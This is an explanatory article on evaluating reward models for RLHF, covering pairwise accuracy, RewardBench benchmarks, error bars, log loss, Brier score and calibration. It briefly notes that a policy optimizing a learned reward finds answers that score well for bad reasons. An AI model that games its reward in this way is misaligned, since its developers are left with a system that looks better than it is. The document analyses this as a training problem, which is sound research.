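# Evaluation metrics for preference and reward models beyond training loss

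## How a reward model is trained and what can be measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Some authors call it a "preference model". Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on comparisons between answers instead of a hand-written measure of success. Comparisons are useful because most people can say which of two answers helped them more, even though nobody has a formula for a helpful answer.

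Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the approach to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. They also note that learning the reward as a separate step makes it possible to evaluate the reward model in isolation, before any policy (the language model under training) learns from it. Researchers disagree about what that evaluation should measure, and much of the disagreement stems from how reward models are trained.

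### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person, another AI model or an automatic check. Comparing answers is easier for a rater than grading them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is more accurate. One prompt can also yield many pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one. Each ranking gives between 6 and 36 pairs.

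Most reward models are modified language models. Developers take a model that already follows instructions and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer.

A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, links the scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

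The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives the reward of each answer plus random noise and picks the answer with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the chance that A wins is the logistic function of the difference in reward. This model is crude because, as Zhao notes, real labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. Zhao defends it as a source of a simple loss, not as a full account of preference.

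The loss follows directly. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Write the margin m for the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other answer. The model gave the observed label the probability σ(m), so the pair costs

−ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m))

and the average of this cost over all pairs is the log loss. A model that scores both answers equally pays ln 2, about 0.693, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, and the cost approaches zero as the margin grows. In the other direction it has no limit: a pair in the wrong order with a margin of −5 costs about 5. The pressure that training puts on a pair equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so a pair with a margin of 2 pulls with a force of 0.12 and a pair with a margin of −1.5 with a force of 0.82. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a model minimizes it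 on average by stating the true probabilities.

### Why only differences in score have meaning

Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt raises both scores in each pair by 10, so the margin, the probability and the loss stay the same. More generally, Zhao proves that any constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The data therefore don't determine where zero lies, and it can lie in a different place for every prompt. Zeng and colleagues likewise state that the best-fitting reward function is generally not unique, but becomes unique once the score of a reference answer is fixed.

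Reward model scores are informative only when comparing answers to the same prompt. A score of 3.1 for an answer about cooking and −0.4 for an answer about tenancy law do not show that the cooking answer is better or that the legal one is bad. The usual metrics for reward models therefore use margins, which are the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

### Five pairs as an example

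Take a reward model and five preference pairs that it did not see in training, with margins of 2, 1, 0.5, −0.2 and −1.5.

| Margin | Probability given to the label | Loss | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | yes |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | yes |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | yes |
| −0.2 | 45% | 0.798 | no |
| −1.5 | 18% | 1.701 | no |

Pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, is three out of five, or 60%, which is ten points better than chance. The mean log loss is about 0.683, barely below the 0.693 of a model that assigns 50% to every pair. The model looks better by accuracy mainly because the last pair contributes half of the total loss but counts as only one of two errors.

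Adding a constant to every score changes neither accuracy nor log loss, but multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the log loss. Doubling every margin raises the loss to 0.884, well above chance, and halving every margin lowers it to 0.649, while accuracy stays at 60% in both cases. The model in the table orders the pairs tolerably but is overconfident.

*OR Else* trained its reward model, a small network on top of a frozen Llama model with one billion parameters, on 8,000 pairs. The reward model reached 60 to 61% accuracy on those same pairs. *OR Else* then froze it and used it for every training run in the paper. Whether 60% is poor depends partly on how often the annotators would agree with each other.

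### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. In either case, when the choice is among answers to one prompt, it matters only which answer scores highest, not by how much.

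Policy-gradient methods use more of the numbers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored above average and lowers that of the rest. The common algorithms differ partly in how they work out the average:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network to estimate the expected score.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts from each score the mean score of the other answers to the same prompt. Four answers with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 get weights of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.
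- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the mean of the group and divides by its standard deviation.

A policy that chases a learned score will find answers that score well for bad reasons, so these methods usually add a penalty for drift. The policy maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of the answers the policy now gives. It is zero when nothing has changed. Zhao gives the penalty two jobs: it keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model trained, and it holds back the optimizer, which has to pay for each move towards answers the starting policy thought unlikely. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that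 the probabilities sum to one. For two answers to one prompt, the odds change by a factor of e raised to the score difference divided by β. At β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main PPO runs, a lead of only 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 7.4. A constant added to all the scores again cancels. The penalty is not universal: Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped it as training runs grew longer and the reward functions became harder to exploit.

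Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the same closed form for the reward. The result is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting policy's probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the margin, so DPO can put the expression directly into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A reward model can still be used to label the pairs. The policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair is labeled "preferred" and the other "rejected". Lambert cites discriminator-guided DPO as a method that relabels in this way during training. Standard DPO then uses only the labels, not the scores.

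### Three kinds of truth

Accuracy needs something to be accurate about, and evaluators use three different things.

Human votes are the most direct standard for testing a preference model, because they are what the model is supposed to predict. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark from 2024, takes part of its data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two models. But votes are subjective, and a preference model can lose points for giving the higher score to an answer that a reasonable minority preferred.

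Other benchmarks use checked answers. In *RewardBench 2*, a program verifies whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as avoiding the letter u, people verify the mathematics by hand, and two language models must agree before an answer counts as factually accurate. Most of the 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. Using checked answers removes much of the subjectivity but leaves out questions of taste and tone. Human votes and checked answers seem to rank reward models similarly. Across 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.89 with the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations and at 0.95 with that benchmark's own checked answers. These correlations might be lower across a more varied set of models, since all 17 came from one group.

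The remaining option is a gold reward, which the experimenter treats as the truth and which is often a second, stronger reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy against such a reward as the share of answer pairs for which the two reward functions agree on the sign of the score difference. Unlike a fixed set of votes, a gold reward can score any answer, including new ones the policy produces during training. It also gives numerical scores, so one can measure how far the reward model's scores are from the gold scores as well as how often it orders answers wrongly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) treats these as separate errors and argues that the ordering error may be far smaller than the squared error in the scores. The weakness of this method is that the experiment inherits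 any blind spots in the gold model.

### Reward models that write a judgement first

Some reward models have no scoring layer. A generative reward model is a language model that reads one or more answers, writes an evaluation and then gives a verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes types that state the score in their text and hybrids that write a critique and return a separate number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a version whose score is the log-probability of the verdict token, such as the "A" that marks the first answer as better. At first, developers only prompted general models to act as judges. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), they later fine-tuned the models for the task and more recently trained them by reinforcement learning on verdicts that a program can check.

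Both types are evaluated on the same benchmarks. In the 2025 results of Malik and colleagues, a scalar model with eight billion parameters had the top score, 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as a judge, scored 79.5. Accuracy applies to both types without adjustment. Log loss requires a probability, which a bare written verdict does not provide.

### What to score

Zhao would judge a reward model by its held-out pairwise accuracy, its calibration (whether its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) and its downstream behaviour. Evaluators disagree about which of these should count most. Some focus on whether the model scores the preferred answer higher in pairs it has not seen. Others focus on whether the size of the margin shows how strongly, or how reliably, people prefer one answer to the other. Still others judge the reward model by the quality of the language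 model that results from training on it or selecting with it.

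## The case for scoring direction: accuracy on held-out comparisons

When an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, the dataset records only that A beat B. The label is the same whether A was far better or the annotator nearly chose B. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Log loss depends on the probability the model assigns to each preference, and a single label can't show whether a probability of 70% was right.

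Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, not just rescaling, leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy can therefore be used to compare reward models that score on unrelated scales. Malik and colleagues note that score ranges differ widely between reward models, so they converted scores to ranks when they studied how reward models treat the writing of eight language models. Accuracy also works for models without a scoring layer. When the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched *RewardBench*, a public benchmark and leaderboard, in March 2024, three of the top five entries were language models trained with DPO, whose scores are computed from their own probabilities.

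### Why selection needs only the order

For best-of-N, a perfect ranking is all anyone could want. Razin and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Suppose a reward model orders all answers to a prompt exactly as the gold reward does. Then, for any N candidates, the answer it scores highest is also the one with the highest gold reward:

gold reward of the selected answer = max(gold reward of y₁, …, gold reward of y_N)

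No selection method can return anything better than the best candidate in the draw. Because this holds for every draw, no reward model can do better on average than one that always picks the best candidate, and the proof does not use the margins.

The result applies to perfect accuracy, and real reward models fall well short of it. Below 100%, it matters which pairs a model gets wrong. Four answers to one prompt form six pairs, so a model that swaps only the two worst answers and a model that swaps only the two best both have an accuracy of 83%, but only the first picks the best answer. For selection, counting how often a model ranks the best answer first is therefore more informative than counting correct pairs.

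### The order-consistency argument

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, extend the case from best-of-N to reward modelling in general. They argue that a reward model is for finding good answers, so it's enough to learn the true reward up to an increasing transformation. They call this requirement order consistency, meaning that the learned scores must rank any two answers in the same order as the true rewards. They compare reward models to ordinary neural classifiers, which people use because they are accurate, even though they are often overconfident. In their view, fitting a Bradley-Terry model means seeking calibrated probabilities as well as accuracy, which may be a harder problem than the task requires.

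Evaluators cannot observe the true reward, only labels from fallible annotators. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators pick the better answer at least half the time, and more often as the gap in reward grows. Under that assumption, correcting a wrongly ordered pair always raises expected accuracy, and no model can beat the true ordering on average. For example, if annotators are right about a pair 70% of the time, a model that orders the pair correctly will agree with a random annotator 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a model that orders it wrongly.

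The formal guarantee in the paper is much weaker than this reasoning suggests. If a model agrees with at least 1 − δε of the labels, it orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the pairs correctly, where κ bounds the share of pairs on which annotators fall below a reliability threshold that depends on ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 97%, and a model that matches 99.5% of the labels is guaranteed to order only 70% minus κ of the pairs correctly. Preference data are much noisier than that. In an example in the same paper, with both answers drawn from one language model, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly in one setting and 84% in a far more favourable one. The theorem guarantees little about a reward model with 70% accuracy, so the case for scoring direction depends on the simpler reasoning.

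Sun and colleagues also train reward models without the Bradley-Terry loss, which they present as a more flexible alternative. They label each answer separately as a winner or a loser, train an ordinary classifier on those labels, and use its raw output (the logit) as the reward. The classifier estimates how likely an answer is to win against a random opponent rather than a particular one. They compared this method with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 training runs, covering six base models, two datasets and six levels of label noise.

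An increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it can change the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because that policy's odds of giving one answer over another depend on the size of the difference between their scores. Sun and colleagues name sampling-based optimization and contextual bandits (problems with a single choice per situation) as settings where the order of the scores is enough. The argument for scoring direction is strongest in those settings and weaker for policy-gradient training.

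### From pairs to one right answer in four

RewardBench set the format that most later benchmarks copied. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the *RewardBench* paper explains that the rejected answer is worse for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen answer higher. The four categories of items are Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses the benchmark, follows its official rule and reports a separate accuracy for each category.

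In RewardBench 2 (2025), the right answer has to outscore three wrong ones. Guessing therefore scores only 25%, which leaves more room between a weak model and chance. (ICLR lists the paper as *RewardEval*.) Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. Roughly 70% are previously unpublished queries from real users. The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers. This variety matters because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on.

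They built each domain differently. For factuality, they took some wrong answers from normal use and got others by telling a model to make subtle errors. They then kept only the items on which two AI judges agreed, which removed about 30%. For instruction following, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a reward model might have to choose between an excellent answer that broke the instruction and a poor one that obeyed it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

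The table gives the size of each domain and the scores of three leading models in the paper: a scalar reward model from Skywork and two language models used as judges.

| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the wrong answers | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | factual errors | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | break a checkable instruction | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
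| Math | 183 | wrong result | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | wrong choice to help or refuse | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | off-topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | wrong, where several answers are right | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

Papers in 2026 still used the Skywork model as a reference point. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists it at 84.1, ahead of 82.3 for Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B, a system that judges answers against written criteria. *PoEM* (2026) gives the same 84.1 and reports 61 to 76 for five smaller models that Skywork trained on the same preference data. Other methods beat the Skywork model in single domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 81.9 on instruction following for a method that learns its criteria, against 64.1 for Skywork's model. The same method scored 72.4 on safety, against 96.7 for Skywork's model.

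Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. One of the models that Malik and colleagues trained fell from 83.7 to 68.5. Part of such a drop comes from the change in format, from one wrong answer per prompt to three. Suppose a reward model ranks the right answer above each wrong answer 90% of the time. It will rank the right answer above all three on 90% of prompts if its failures all fall on the same prompts, but on only 70% if they all fall on different ones. The new format can therefore lower this model's score by up to 20 points, even if the questions are no harder.

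### Choices that change the figure

Two evaluators can report different accuracies for the same model on the same benchmark, usually because they differ in how they average results, treat equal scores, or present the answers to a judge.

RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally. Focus has three times as many prompts as instruction following, so one instruction-following item moves the overall score about three times as far as one Focus item. Without Ties, the Skywork model averages 84.7 over the other five domains, but pooling all their prompts would give 89.2 because the model does best in the largest domains. Leaving out Ties also widens Skywork's lead over LMUnit from 2.0 points to 4.2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops Ties because the domain does not fit its setup of one right answer per prompt. Ties has a separate scoring rule that also accounts for margins.

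An average can hide a serious fault. RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, pairs each of three versions of a right answer with each of three versions of a wrong one, which gives nine pairs per prompt. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more polished style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an average of 67.6% for an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. The model scored 88.9% on easy pairs but only 42.1% on hard ones, which is worse than random guessing.

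Equal scores are rare for a scalar model but common for a judge that gives marks from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several of the four answers the same mark, and awarded half a point when the right answer tied for first place with one other, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. Under this rule, a judge that gives every answer a 7 scores 25%, the same as guessing. It would score zero if the right answer had to score higher than all the others. Razin and colleagues define accuracy more strictly in another way, counting a pair with equal gold rewards as right only if the reward model also scores the two answers equally.

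When a judge sees several answers at once, their order can also influence its verdict. On a pairwise test, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 100% if the right answer always comes first, 0% if it always comes second and about 50% if the order is random. One remedy is to show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the judge is right both times, which would give this judge 0%. A scalar reward model scores each answer on its own, so the order cannot affect it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists position bias and variation in protocol among the things to check before trusting a comparison, and it lists pairwise accuracy, listwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy as separate measures.

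Malik and colleagues tested judges in two ways, asking for the best of four answers or for a separate score for each, and reported whichever result was higher. They did this to give the judges their best chance, so the judges' scores on RewardBench 2 are slightly generous compared with those of scalar models.

### Error bars

An accuracy figure is an estimate from a sample of comparisons. If the items are independent, its standard error is

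√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. At 70% on 500 pairs the standard error is about 2 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 74%. At 40% on the 160 instruction-following prompts of RewardBench 2 it is about 3.9 points, and the interval runs from 32% to 48%. Skywork's lead of 4.4 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro in that domain could easily be luck. The lead of 17.8 points that *Support Vector Rubrics* reports there is too large for that.

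Small domains also dominate the standard error of an equally weighted average. Skywork's average of 84.7 over the five domains other than Ties has a standard error of about 1 point. Instruction following and math together contain 19% of the prompts in those domains but contribute about 86% of the variance. If we treat the scores of Skywork and LMUnit as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.5 points. Skywork's lead is then a little over one standard error with Ties included and nearly three without it.

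Evaluators sometimes make their samples smaller still. *Beyond Rubrics* sets aside 100 prompts from each of the five domains to develop its method and tests on the rest, which leaves only 60 for instruction following. With 60 prompts, the standard error at 40% accuracy is 6.3 points. The paper averages three runs, which reduces the error from the judge's randomness but not the error from having so few prompts. RM-Bench is larger, with 1,327 prompts and nearly 12,000 pairs, but the nine pairs from each prompt share the same content. Treating them as independent could make the reported standard error up to three times too small.

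Two models tested on the same items need a paired test. Both will get most of the easy items right and many of the hard ones wrong, and those items reveal nothing about which model is better. Only the items on which they disagree do. Suppose that model A gets 365 of 500 pairs right (73%) and model B gets 350 right (70%). If we treat the two results as independent, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 2.9 points, so it means little. The paired analysis depends on how often the models disagree:

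| | A right, B wrong | A wrong, B right | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | 20 | 5 | 1.0 point |
| Dissimilar models | 70 | 55 | 2.2 points |

Suppose two similar models, A and B, disagree on 25 held-out comparisons, and A is right on 20 of them. If neither model were better, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 240 tries, so this is strong evidence that A is better. A split of 70 to 55 would be weak evidence, even if each model's overall accuracy were the same as in the first case. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a leaderboard that publishes only totals, so evaluators should publish the result for each item.

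### Leaks and tuning

Error bars account for luck in the choice of items, but not for developers training on the test items or trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best benchmark score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists data contamination among the main weaknesses of existing benchmarks. Many reward model benchmarks take their prompts from well-known tests of language models, which makes overlap with training data more likely. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts in RewardBench 2 with twenty such tests and removed any overlap. That protected the benchmark when it was released, but its prompts and answers have been public since then.

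There is better evidence that developers tune models to a benchmark than that its test data leaks into training. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed more closely for their own models than for other developers' models. They suggest that those developers may have optimized for the first version. Another possible explanation is that the other developers' models were more varied.

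Their training experiments are more telling because the models differ in little except their data. They trained some reward models on the Tulu preference mix and others on the Skywork mix, which its makers assembled to score highly on existing benchmarks. With the same base model, the same learning rate and one pass through the data, the results were:

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Human votes (Preference Proxy Evaluations) |
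|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix, two models | 78.8 and 78.7 | 60.0 and 58.9 | 63.5 and 63.4 |
| Skywork mix, one model | 87.1 | 65.8 | 61.0 |

The Skywork data added about 8 points on RewardBench and 6 or 7 on RewardBench 2, but the resulting model agreed slightly less often with human votes. Developers can therefore gain many points on a benchmark without getting better at predicting what people prefer. The result doesn't show that test items leaked, because the Skywork data are strong on safety and on staying on topic, which both benchmarks reward, and public votes may depend on other qualities.

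Results from a wider range of models support the same conclusion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports the same RewardBench 2 score, 76.7, for QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. On human votes, QRM-Gemma scores 52.3, barely above chance, and Nemotron scores 64.2. Across all 21 models in that comparison, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of about zero with scores on human votes and about 0.23 with scores on the checked answers in Preference Proxy Evaluations. Malik and colleagues found much higher correlations, 0.89 and 0.95, for their own 17 models, but these depend partly on three very weak models, some of which they had trained on deliberately reversed labels. Without those three, the correlation with human votes drops to about 0.46.

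These findings count against relying on one public benchmark more than against accuracy itself. A reward model that has memorized the test items will also have a misleadingly low log loss on them. The best protection is a private set of recent comparisons on the kinds of prompts and answers the reward model will score in use. Razin and colleagues add that accuracy can mislead when the test answers differ substantially from those the policy writes. To avoid this, a developer can collect a few hundred pairs of answers from the policy itself, and annotators only have to choose between the two answers in each pair.

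## The case for scoring magnitude: probabilities, margins and preference strength

Best-of-N needs only the order of the answers to one prompt, but other decisions depend on how much better one answer is than another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. If the mediocre result is worth 0, success is worth +1 and the risky action succeeds 90% of the time, the better choice depends on the value of the catastrophe. At −5, the risky action averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so it is better than the safe one. At −20, it averages −1.1, so it is worse. The three outcomes have the same order in both cases, so a reward model's perfect accuracy in ranking them isn't enough to identify the better action.

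Averages over many prompts raise the same difficulty. Suppose policy A gives a much better answer to a medical question and policy B writes a slightly better poem. Rankings of the answers to each prompt record one win for each policy, and they would look the same if the large difference were in the poems. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method that sees only per-prompt rankings can always pick the better of two such policies. The proof assumes that the developer must choose one of the two. If a single policy could give the best answer to every prompt, there would be no trade-off, and rankings would be enough to find it. In practice, one network of limited capacity has to serve all prompts, so some trade-offs remain.

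Magnitude can also help a reward model get the order right. If A beats C by 3 points and beats B by only 0.5, then B should beat C by 2.5, even though nobody compared B with C. The labels "A over B" and "A over C" alone don't show whether B or C is better.

### How a model can learn magnitude from yes-or-no labels

A preference label doesn't record strength, but disagreement between labels does carry some information about it. If a share p of annotators would choose answer A over answer B, the margin that minimizes the average log loss is

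m = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula solved for the margin. At 100%, the margin has no finite value. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training would push the two scores apart indefinitely.

Unanimous labels also don't determine the relative sizes of the margins. If everyone ranks three answers A, B, C, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit the labels, and so do scores of 10, 1 and 0. Multiplying either set by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. In principle, then, Bradley-Terry training recovers magnitude only because annotators sometimes disagree.

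Large preference datasets usually contain each comparison only once, so every label looks certain. Kaufmann and colleagues explain why the margins are often still informative. The model gives each answer a single score, which makes its preferences consistent, and a neural network tends to give similar answers similar scores. Labels on similar pairs therefore act a little like repeated votes on the same pair. In their simulations, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model recovered distances between items about equally well from error-free labels and from labels of which 8% were wrong. The network's smoothness apparently contributed more to this recovery than the label noise did. But the true values in these simulations came from another small neural network, so it was safe to assume that similar items had similar values. That assumption is less safe in mathematics, where one wrong digit can turn a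 good answer into a bad one.

Even a perfectly fitted margin measures how reliably people choose an answer, which may differ from how much the choice matters. The best margin is 4.6 whether 99% of annotators prefer the version of a letter without a typo or 99% prefer the answer with the correct drug dose. These equal margins reflect equal differences in value only if the noise in annotators' judgements is the same size for both comparisons, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The arguments from risk and from averages depend on magnitudes that measure value, but most of the metrics below test how well magnitudes match preference probabilities.

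### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss is not the only scoring rule that rewards a model for stating the true probability. Another proper rule is the Brier score, which for a preference pair is

(1 − q)²

where q is the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. Evaluators average it over all pairs. It runs from 0 to 1, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The table shows what four models would score on average on this pair.

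| Stated probability that A wins | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| 99% | 70% | 1.389 | 0.294 |

Accuracy is the same for the last three models. Under both scoring rules, the model that states 70% scores best, and the Brier score for a stated 90% is no better than for a coin toss. Some plausible measures don't give the best score to the model that states 70%. If evaluators averaged the probability given to the label that occurred, the model in the table would get 0.3 + 0.4q, where q is now its stated probability for A, and could raise its score by stating 100%.

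The two rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A pair in the wrong order with a margin of −10 has a log loss of 10 and a Brier score of just under 1. A few mislabelled pairs can therefore dominate a confident model's log loss, while the Brier score limits their effect. The five pairs in the first example, whose log loss was 0.683, have a Brier score of 0.240. Doubling every margin raises it to 0.271 and halving every margin lowers it to 0.229, so the model is overconfident by both measures.

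Neither number shows whether a model fails to tell good answers from bad ones or can tell them apart but overstates its confidence, although log loss can be split into a part for each problem. Many evaluators therefore report calibration separately.

### Expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time. To check this, evaluators sort the pairs into bins by stated probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

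ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total number of pairs. In the following example with 100 pairs, each stated probability is for the answer the model favours, so it is never below 50%.

| Bin | Pairs | Average stated probability | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 40 | 58% | 22 (55%) | 3 points |
| 65–80% | 30 | 72% | 18 (60%) | 12 points |
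| 80–100% | 30 | 90% | 21 (70%) | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.108. The model's accuracy is 61%, while its average stated probability is about 72%. Some of this error could be due to chance. With so few pairs in each bin, even a perfectly calibrated model that stated these probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.06, because random gaps in either direction count as error. The result also depends on where the evaluator sets the bin boundaries.

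The order of the answers also affects measured calibration. Preference datasets often list the preferred answer in a fixed position, so every pair has the same label. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 70% to the answer it ranks higher in each pair and is right 70% of the time. If an evaluator records only the probability of the preferred answer, that probability is 70% on most pairs and 30% on the rest, but the label always counts the preferred answer as the winner. The ECE is then 0.42, even though the model has no calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every pair in both orders, with opposite labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which learns rewards for simulated control tasks, reports both ECE with ten bins and Brier scores. Its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range because the preferred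 item always comes second.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and calibration is useful only if the model also tells good responses from bad. A model that gives 50% to every pair can't do this, yet its ECE is zero when both orders are included. *SWE-RM* (2025), which presents a reward model that judges attempts at software tasks without running the code, argues that calibrated scores introduce no systematic bias into policy updates, because attempts scored at 0.7 succeed 70% of the time. But if 70% of all attempts succeed, a model that gives every attempt 0.7 is also calibrated, and a policy can't learn anything from it.

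Developers have plotted calibration since the early days of RLHF for language models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the score differences of Anthropic's preference models with how often people chose the higher-scoring answer. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Calibration mattered to Bai and colleagues because they were about to use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

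### Calibration on RewardBench 2

A more recent test covers many models at once. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, took the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and turned the scores of the four answers to each prompt into probabilities. The natural extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to four answers is the Plackett-Luce model:

P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

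The formula printed in their appendix uses the raw scores instead of their exponentials, which makes sense only if the scores are already positive weights. They pooled the four probabilities from every prompt, sorted them into ten bins and computed the ECE. They left out the Ties domain and two models whose training method doesn't produce Bradley-Terry scores.

Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The ranking of models by ECE correlated most strongly with their overall benchmark score, though the correlation was far from perfect. Among the domains, the correlation was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more gradual in Focus and Safety, whereas in Math and instruction following a small slip in a calculation or a constraint makes an answer wrong. The weaker correlations may also arise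 because Math and instruction following supply only about a fifth of the prompts in the pooled ECE and so have little influence on it.

The overall correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that calibration is a separate quality from accuracy. If a model always gives its top-scored answer nearly 100% and has accuracy a, that answer is correct with frequency a and each of the other three with frequency (1 − a)/3. The ECE is then (1 − a)/2, which is 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. Among very overconfident models, accuracy therefore determines ECE. The test also uses answers that are right or wrong by construction, so it measures whether a stated 70% means a 70% chance of being correct, not whether 70% of people would prefer the answer. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of poor calibration on the trained policy to future work.

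### Mean margin and the Ties score

The simplest measure of magnitude is the mean margin, which is 0.36 for the five pairs in the first example. Doubling every score doubles it to 0.72 without making the model any better. If one model has a mean margin of 3 and another has 1, we therefore can't tell from the margins which is better.

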